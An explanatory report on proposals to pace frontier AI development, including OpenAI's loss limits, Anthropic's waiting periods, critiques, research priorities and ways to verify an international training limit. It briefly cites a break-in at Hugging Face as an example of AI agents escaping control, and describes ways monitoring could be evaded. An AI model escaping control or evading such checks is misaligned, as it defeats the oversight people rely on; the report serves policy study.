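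Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Nobody would train past a limit until researchers reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. He expected "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's models reached an average loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what those capabilities would be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model with that loss typically gives the correct token about a 50% chance.

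He also published OpenAI's measurements, although competitors could see from them where the company stood. METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the older rate but takes about seven weeks at the recent one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit after the first signs of trouble.

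### Problems with a limit on loss

A model's average loss depends on how a company divides text into tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose one company splits a document into 1,000 tokens, and its model has a total loss of 700, or 0.70 per token. Another company splits the same document into 1,400 tokens. If its model predicts the document equally well, the total is still 700, but the average is 0.50, so the model appears to be far beyond the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

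The omission of later training is harder to fix. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage. He published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's on 4 December, and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought a complete system of limits would have to make up for several drawbacks of using loss.

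*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then probably build still smarter ones without breaking the perplexity limit. Companies could also cheat, for example by making a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Because −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would then give even an extremely capable model infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that trick, but others would be less obvious.

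A limit on loss also leaves companies free to discover better training methods and save them for later. If the limit ended, or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could jump. This resembles the old objection that chips would keep improving during a pause, except that here the companies themselves would be saving up the improvements. Larsen and his colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add further limits once they had accepted one. Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance.

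On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added a more ambitious aim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Altman explained that the limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety measures. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they were proposing a future limit rather than an immediate halt.

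### Too little

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, he decided that 50 had been too generous and that he should have written 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) asks readers to suppose that six more generations of Anthropic's model, Claude, would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one.

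Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind Anthropic. Amodei believes the company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages a race to superintelligence as well as a race in safety, and that its idea of the top is "woefully inadequate". The strategy also gives any company that considers itself the most responsible a permanent reason to stay in the lead.

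Lifland called the second essay a step in the right direction but disagreed with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

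A country with a modest lead can slow down without an agreement if a year or two of alignment work is enough, but not if the work takes a decade. Neither man can show how long it will take, but a policy that includes talks with China would be useful under both estimates.

### Too convenient, or too slow

Other critics doubted the companies' sincerity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's June proposal was not "a genuine call to slow down" and that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* notes that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because the revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the November commitments, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post. Share prices can rise for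 many reasons, but the increase suggests that shareholders did not expect a 14-day wait to cost much.

People who opposed any slowdown objected that it would delay AI's benefits. One comment in Mowshowitz's August collection compared the request to telling children on 19 December that they must wait until February for their Christmas presents. Amodei himself made the argument more seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

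About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean roughly 500,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, a month's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 16,000. Someone who takes the 5% median estimate from the AI Impacts survey seriously might easily believe that it would, but anyone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a delay wouldn't reduce it, has good reason to object. The waiting period would somewhat reduce the number of deaths caused by delay, because medical researchers could use a new model immediately.

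### What governments have done

Governments have moved towards Amodei's first step and, to a lesser extent, his third. By his account, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry, which is weaker than requiring them. During a Chinese state visit in September, the United States also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A hotline can help governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't commit either country to training fewer or smaller models.

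American states have passed more rules than Congress. By 9 September, California's legislature had passed the four state bills that OpenAI endorsed, and they were awaiting the governor's decision. The bills dealt with independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for children who use chatbots, and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. None would limit the speed of development. Lehane urged Congress to pass national requirements before it adjourned, but at the end of November Amodei was still describing an "early outline" of possible legislation. He wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause.

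Part of the delay is technical. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objects that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that don't exist yet. For instance, there is no agreed way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and no established profession of certified assessors. Legislators could pass these requirements into law, but officials would struggle to enforce them until researchers had done several years of work.

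### Danger, evidence or commercial position

The break-in at Hugging Face explains at most part of the change, because Anthropic had asked a month earlier for a way to slow or pause AI. The July signatories also didn't mention the incident in their statement, which concerns the automation of AI research. The break-in probably affected what came next, since Amodei named it as one of his two reasons in September and it gave both companies a concrete example of agents escaping control.

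New evidence about the speed of progress fits the timing better. METR dates the acceleration in OpenAI's loss to around February 2026, and the company's researchers would have seen it long before the public did. Anthropic's warning about self-improvement, the July statement and OpenAI's support for bills it had previously declined to endorse all followed within about seven months. Lehane and Amodei both say faster progress changed their minds. Companies may give flattering accounts of their motives, but OpenAI published data that help its competitors, for no obvious commercial reason.

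A strong commercial position explains the timing much less well. The pause proposed in March 2023 would have protected OpenAI's lead for six months, and Altman still didn't sign. Senior scientists at companies in very different positions also signed the July statement, from OpenAI and Google to much smaller firms such as Safe Superintelligence.

Commercial interests are much more visible in the terms. Anthropic proposed 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopted 14 for itself. OpenAI wants shared limits but has not announced any that it will observe alone. This is understandable for a company that expects its competitors to continue, and the July signatories described the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic's delayed training run will be a small test in January. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve security and alignment, so it should postpone the run again if that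 work is unfinished.

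## How expectations about coordination shape alignment research

Dario Amodei's proposed waiting periods would give alignment researchers a few more months, while a worldwide halt could give them decades. Some problems are worth starting only if decades are available. Researchers' beliefs about which agreements are likely therefore affect which problems they choose, even if they never work on an agreement themselves.

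### Projects for two years and for twenty

A researcher who expects AI to take over AI research within two or three years has good reason to study the models that exist now. Testing a current model, or improving a training method that companies already use, can produce results within months. A general theory of how trained systems come to have goals could be far more valuable, but it may take decades and may be useless if unfinished. Slow experiments have the same problem, such as a ten-year study of how people's reliance on an AI adviser changes.

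An example with invented numbers shows how beliefs about agreements affect this choice. Suppose a theory programme takes ten years and is worth 10 units if researchers finish it and nothing if they don't. Projects on current models take two years and are worth 1 unit each, so a researcher can complete five in ten years, but only one if two years remain. If p is the chance of having ten years rather than two, theory is worth 10p on average and the shorter projects are worth 1 + 4p. Theory is better if p is above 1/6, or about 17%. For someone who expects AI to advance quickly by default, much of p is the chance that governments or companies agree to slow down. Two researchers could agree on every technical question and still choose different projects because one puts that chance at 10% and the other at 25%.

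Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use today's techniques look most valuable in the 2027 scenario, while outreach to students is useful only in the later ones. The note concludes that people who can start work immediately probably have the most influence over the risk of an AI takeover if full automation comes soon. Funders probably have more influence if it comes somewhat later, because finding good uses for large sums takes time.

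Short horizons also make it attractive to have AI systems do alignment research, because a company could run thousands of copies of a model but nobody can train thousands of human specialists in two years. This plan depends on a period when AI systems are good enough to do the research but still weak enough for people to control. Forethought expects that period to be longer if AI advances slowly, so people who rely on automated research also have a reason to want a slowdown at the right moment.

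Pessimism about agreements can be partly self-fulfilling. In its 2027 case, Forethought assumes that no binding international agreement on the most powerful AI will exist by then. That forecast is plausible, but if everyone who accepts it works only on current models, nobody will have started the theoretical work that a long halt would make worthwhile, or developed the inspection methods that governments would want before agreeing to a halt.

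Theory has become a much smaller share of conference papers on AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI research treats racism, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 2,182 on AI safety. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 over the same period, so agent foundations went from about six papers to about eight. Shorter horizons could explain the smaller share, as could the arrival of language models that anyone can experiment on.

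### What an extra year is worth

If the field's output equals (staff)^0.5 × years, doubling the staff multiplies output by 1.41, while doubling the time multiplies it by 2. Nobody has measured this relationship. The formula is based on the assumptions that additional researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work and that each additional year is worth as much as the last.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field's technical staff grew from 300 to 600 in three years. By this formula, that growth raised the field's yearly output by 41%. If the field has three years left, doubling the staff again would be worth as much as an extra 15 months at its current size.

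By the same formula, if the 45 people at groups campaigning for a pause or halt joined the 600 technical researchers instead, research output would rise by 3.7%, equivalent to about 40 extra days over three years. Campaigning therefore helps alignment research more if it delays AI development by more than 40 days. This rough comparison assumes that the campaigners would make average researchers, and it leaves out Scott Alexander's worry that a campaign might slow only the careful companies.

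The result depends heavily on the exponent, especially for plans that rely on AI researchers. The last column of this table shows what a hundred times the present staff could do in six months:

| Exponent on staff | Effect of doubling staff | Output of 100 times the staff in six months, in years of present work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 13 |

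*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* also assumes its exponents, using about 0.7 for an AI company that grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Both apply to research that makes AI more capable. Alignment theory might have a lower exponent, since a new theorist often starts a separate line of work instead of speeding up an existing one.

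There may also be a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up progress, which no exponent captures. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and try again. He thinks better tools raise the ceiling over time, but writes that the speed of this effect has "barely been studied". He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

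Extra time is worth more than the formula implies if the field keeps growing. If staff continued to double every three years, having six years instead of three would multiply total output by about 2.4. But if a halt also stops companies from training new models, the time is worth less to researchers who study models, because they would have nothing new to examine. This was Amodei's objection to pausing in 2023. Theorists would lose much less, which is another reason a long halt would favour theory.

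### What company safety teams publish

If employers, credit or training steer researchers away from coordination, signs of this should appear in their publications. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered how each topic affects a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

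| Topic | Share of papers | Likely effect on the business |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 39% | Makes products more helpful |
| Interpretability | 24% | Attracts technical staff and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Helps to satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 4% | Could make products less useful |
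| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0% | Little incentive expected |

The most common topic also has the clearest commercial benefit. But the companies may keep some safety research private, particularly if it would help attackers or competitors. Delaney and colleagues also excluded technical work that supports governance, so the table doesn't show whether the companies neglect it.

If the employer is the main cause, university researchers would be expected to choose noticeably different topics from company researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. A search of titles and abstracts for terms connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, matched only 4% of company papers and only 6% of university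 papers.

The category closest to coordination covers disclosure, auditing and standards. It contained about 7 of the companies' 1,527 papers and 15 of the universities' 3,578, or between 0.4% and 0.5% of each group's output. Companies and universities differed more on topics that could embarrass a company. Universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation, and research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities.

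The desire for citations could explain why the two groups are otherwise so alike. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers received 78 citations on average and university papers 22. Even after accounting for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage for work funded by large technology companies, and finds that such work is more insular. A young academic who wants to be cited therefore has a reason to work on the same topics as the companies. However, companies also have more computing power and better-known models, so their citations may not come from their choice of topics.

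Both groups may simply prefer problems they can measure. In Silva's sample, 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and about 1% studied people. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about technical governance and policy, and one of those concerned the welfare of AI systems. This small share is weak evidence of neglect, because about three quarters of all the papers in the study came from machine learning conferences, and work on treaties or regulation usually appears elsewhere.

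The count would also be higher if it included the 183 papers on regulation, public-sector AI and rights law that Silva classed as AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. So ethics researchers already know a good deal about rules and audits, but safety researchers seldom work with them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship across twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. About 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

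This separation fits the explanation based on training, since the two fields use different methods and newcomers learn one set or the other. Fellowships can move people between the fields, but only on a small scale. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025, compared with the 2,000 or more graduates expected from research fellowships in 2026.

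### Whether the focus on alignment serves developers

In 2025, Stephen Casper, a technical AI safety researcher, argued that the field treats an institutional problem as a technical one. Alignment makes an AI system do what its operators want. Casper reasoned that this is enough for safety only if interactions among many systems and institutions can't cause a catastrophe, and if everyone who controls a powerful system is responsible and means well. He thought neither condition was likely to hold. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users wish, whether that is producing electricity or destroying cities, so the remaining danger comes from governments.

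Casper argued that the field emphasizes alignment because it is full of people trained to solve well-defined technical problems. He also argued that the emphasis suits AI companies, because it implies that the public should fear the technology more than the firms, and that the firms can make everyone safe by building and aligning superintelligence. He wanted the field to prioritize government expertise, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

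*Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, supports part of this with an argument about incentives. Suppose a developer could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. Among 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths. The developer keeps the whole profit but, from a selfish point of view, risks only their own life. Better alignment may even increase the danger for a while, since it can make a system useful enough that many people will want to deploy it even though it is not quite trustworthy.

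Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that Casper was arguing against people who hardly exist. Byrnes said that he and nearly every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competition between companies all the time. He also cited actions, such as MIRI's move from technical research to governance. Casper answered that he cared more about what people did than what they said, and that most people working on alignment techniques acted as if alignment were enough. Byrnes thought this was circular, because anyone who defines the community as people doing technical work will find that its members do technical work.

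The evidence about what researchers believe favours Byrnes. Roughly two thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or slowing AI, which suggests they did not think technical work was sufficient. One researcher told Casper that they did technical work because they were best at it, but gave almost all of their donations to AI governance. The near-even split between technical and non-technical staff also supports Byrnes, although few of the non-technical staff work on slowing AI down.

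Casper's claim about developers is partly right. The topics companies publish most about tend to help their business. But universities leave out much the same subjects as companies do, and MIRI spent years on alignment with nothing to sell. So companies may benefit from the emphasis and encourage it without having caused it.

Casper and Byrnes's deeper disagreement is technical. Casper thought alignment methods were probably already good enough, in which case more work on them adds little and may speed up AI or make it easier to misuse. Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align than current ones. He compared the situation to research on dangerous pathogens, where inventing better precautions isn't a waste of time just because some laboratories don't take adequate ones, and other people can meanwhile campaign for stricter rules. Another reader doubted that today's institutional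 problems would last, because AI far more capable than people would change how institutions work within a few decades. Whether the field neglects coordination therefore depends on how hard alignment will be, which can't be determined from the field's staff numbers or publications.

### Checking a limit on training

*Technical AI governance* means using technical analysis and tools to help people govern AI. It includes verification research and requires many of the skills alignment researchers already have.

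One of the most complete proposals comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses. Governments would check the limit as follows:

1. They prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
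2. They find the existing AI chips. Owners have to declare them, and governments check the declarations against sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors can also demand to visit a suspicious site.
3. They track new chips from the factory, which is practical because few companies can make them.
4. They require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
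5. Inspectors with continuing access to each facility determine whether the chips are running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. They can rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result, and switch off chips whose use they can't verify.

The proposed limit is a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues preferred a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. The treaty therefore also restricts research on such methods.

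A rough calculation explains the choice of 16 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. If it achieves half that in practice, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand hidden chips would need 23 days.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, describes a precedent for having inspectors live beside a sensitive site. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty Americans lived next to a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But a missile is much easier to recognise than a prohibited training run, which uses the same chips and buildings as permitted work.

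### How a government could cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the computing that governments declare and checking that they have no undeclared computing. It describes six fairly independent ways to do this. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify an agreement with confidence. For now, they expect that a determined government could get around the equipment, and they say it is unclear how well the other three methods would work.

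Telling training apart from ordinary use illustrates the difficulty. Training usually makes the chips work harder, so a program could learn to recognise it from power use and data traffic. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government could slow its training to make it look like ordinary use. This might double the time or the number of chips required, but a government willing to break a treaty might well accept this.

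Recent measurements show that power meters alone reveal little about hidden computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing the power readings of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the readings ruled out almost nothing. A schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy could hide at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also rerun the declared work and the other restrictions were at their tightest.

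If the same 5.9% share applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, it would equal 590 chips. At half speed, they could complete a prohibited run in under six weeks. Inspectors would need to combine power readings with other evidence, as Baker and colleagues recommend.

Such evidence could come from a record of all traffic into and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record this traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world, in a form that both sides trust. Inspectors could later compare the record with what the owner declared. The design is still schematic, and other methods would have to determine whether the recorded work was allowed.

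Small secret sites are a more serious gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a government could develop better training methods on a few hidden chips and then use those methods openly in a large monitored facility. Inspectors could review declared training runs for unfamiliar methods, but that wouldn't help if the government also did the training in secret.

Most of these proposals do not address political questions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the technical feasibility of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, but does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. It also leaves out the graphics chips in home computers.

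### Who works on verification

No reliable count of verification researchers exists, but the field looks very small. The MIRI draft, the report by Baker and colleagues and the study of power readings have 11 authors between them, one of whom worked on two of the three. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts. AMC Insights reports that about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students spent two days in April 2026 looking for lessons in past inspections, but most presumably work on other weapons. A reasonable guess is that dozens of people work mainly on verifying AI agreements, compared with about 600 in technical AI safety as a whole.

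The case for neglect is also strongest for verification. Someone who thinks a treaty is unlikely can defend having few campaigners, but many of the unsolved problems in verification are ordinary computer science, which technical researchers could work on without doing diplomacy. Baker and colleagues list, for example, how to detect code written to fool an inspector who reruns part of a job, and how to predict the power a given task should use. Solutions would also be useful without a treaty, because a national regulator or a group of companies that agreed to slow down would need similar checks.

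How much time people expect to have also matters. Engineers may need years to design tamper-proof enclosures and network devices and have others try to defeat them, so someone who expects AI to overtake human researchers in 2027 has little reason to begin. Programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers need no new technology, so governments could set them up while engineers work on the hardware.
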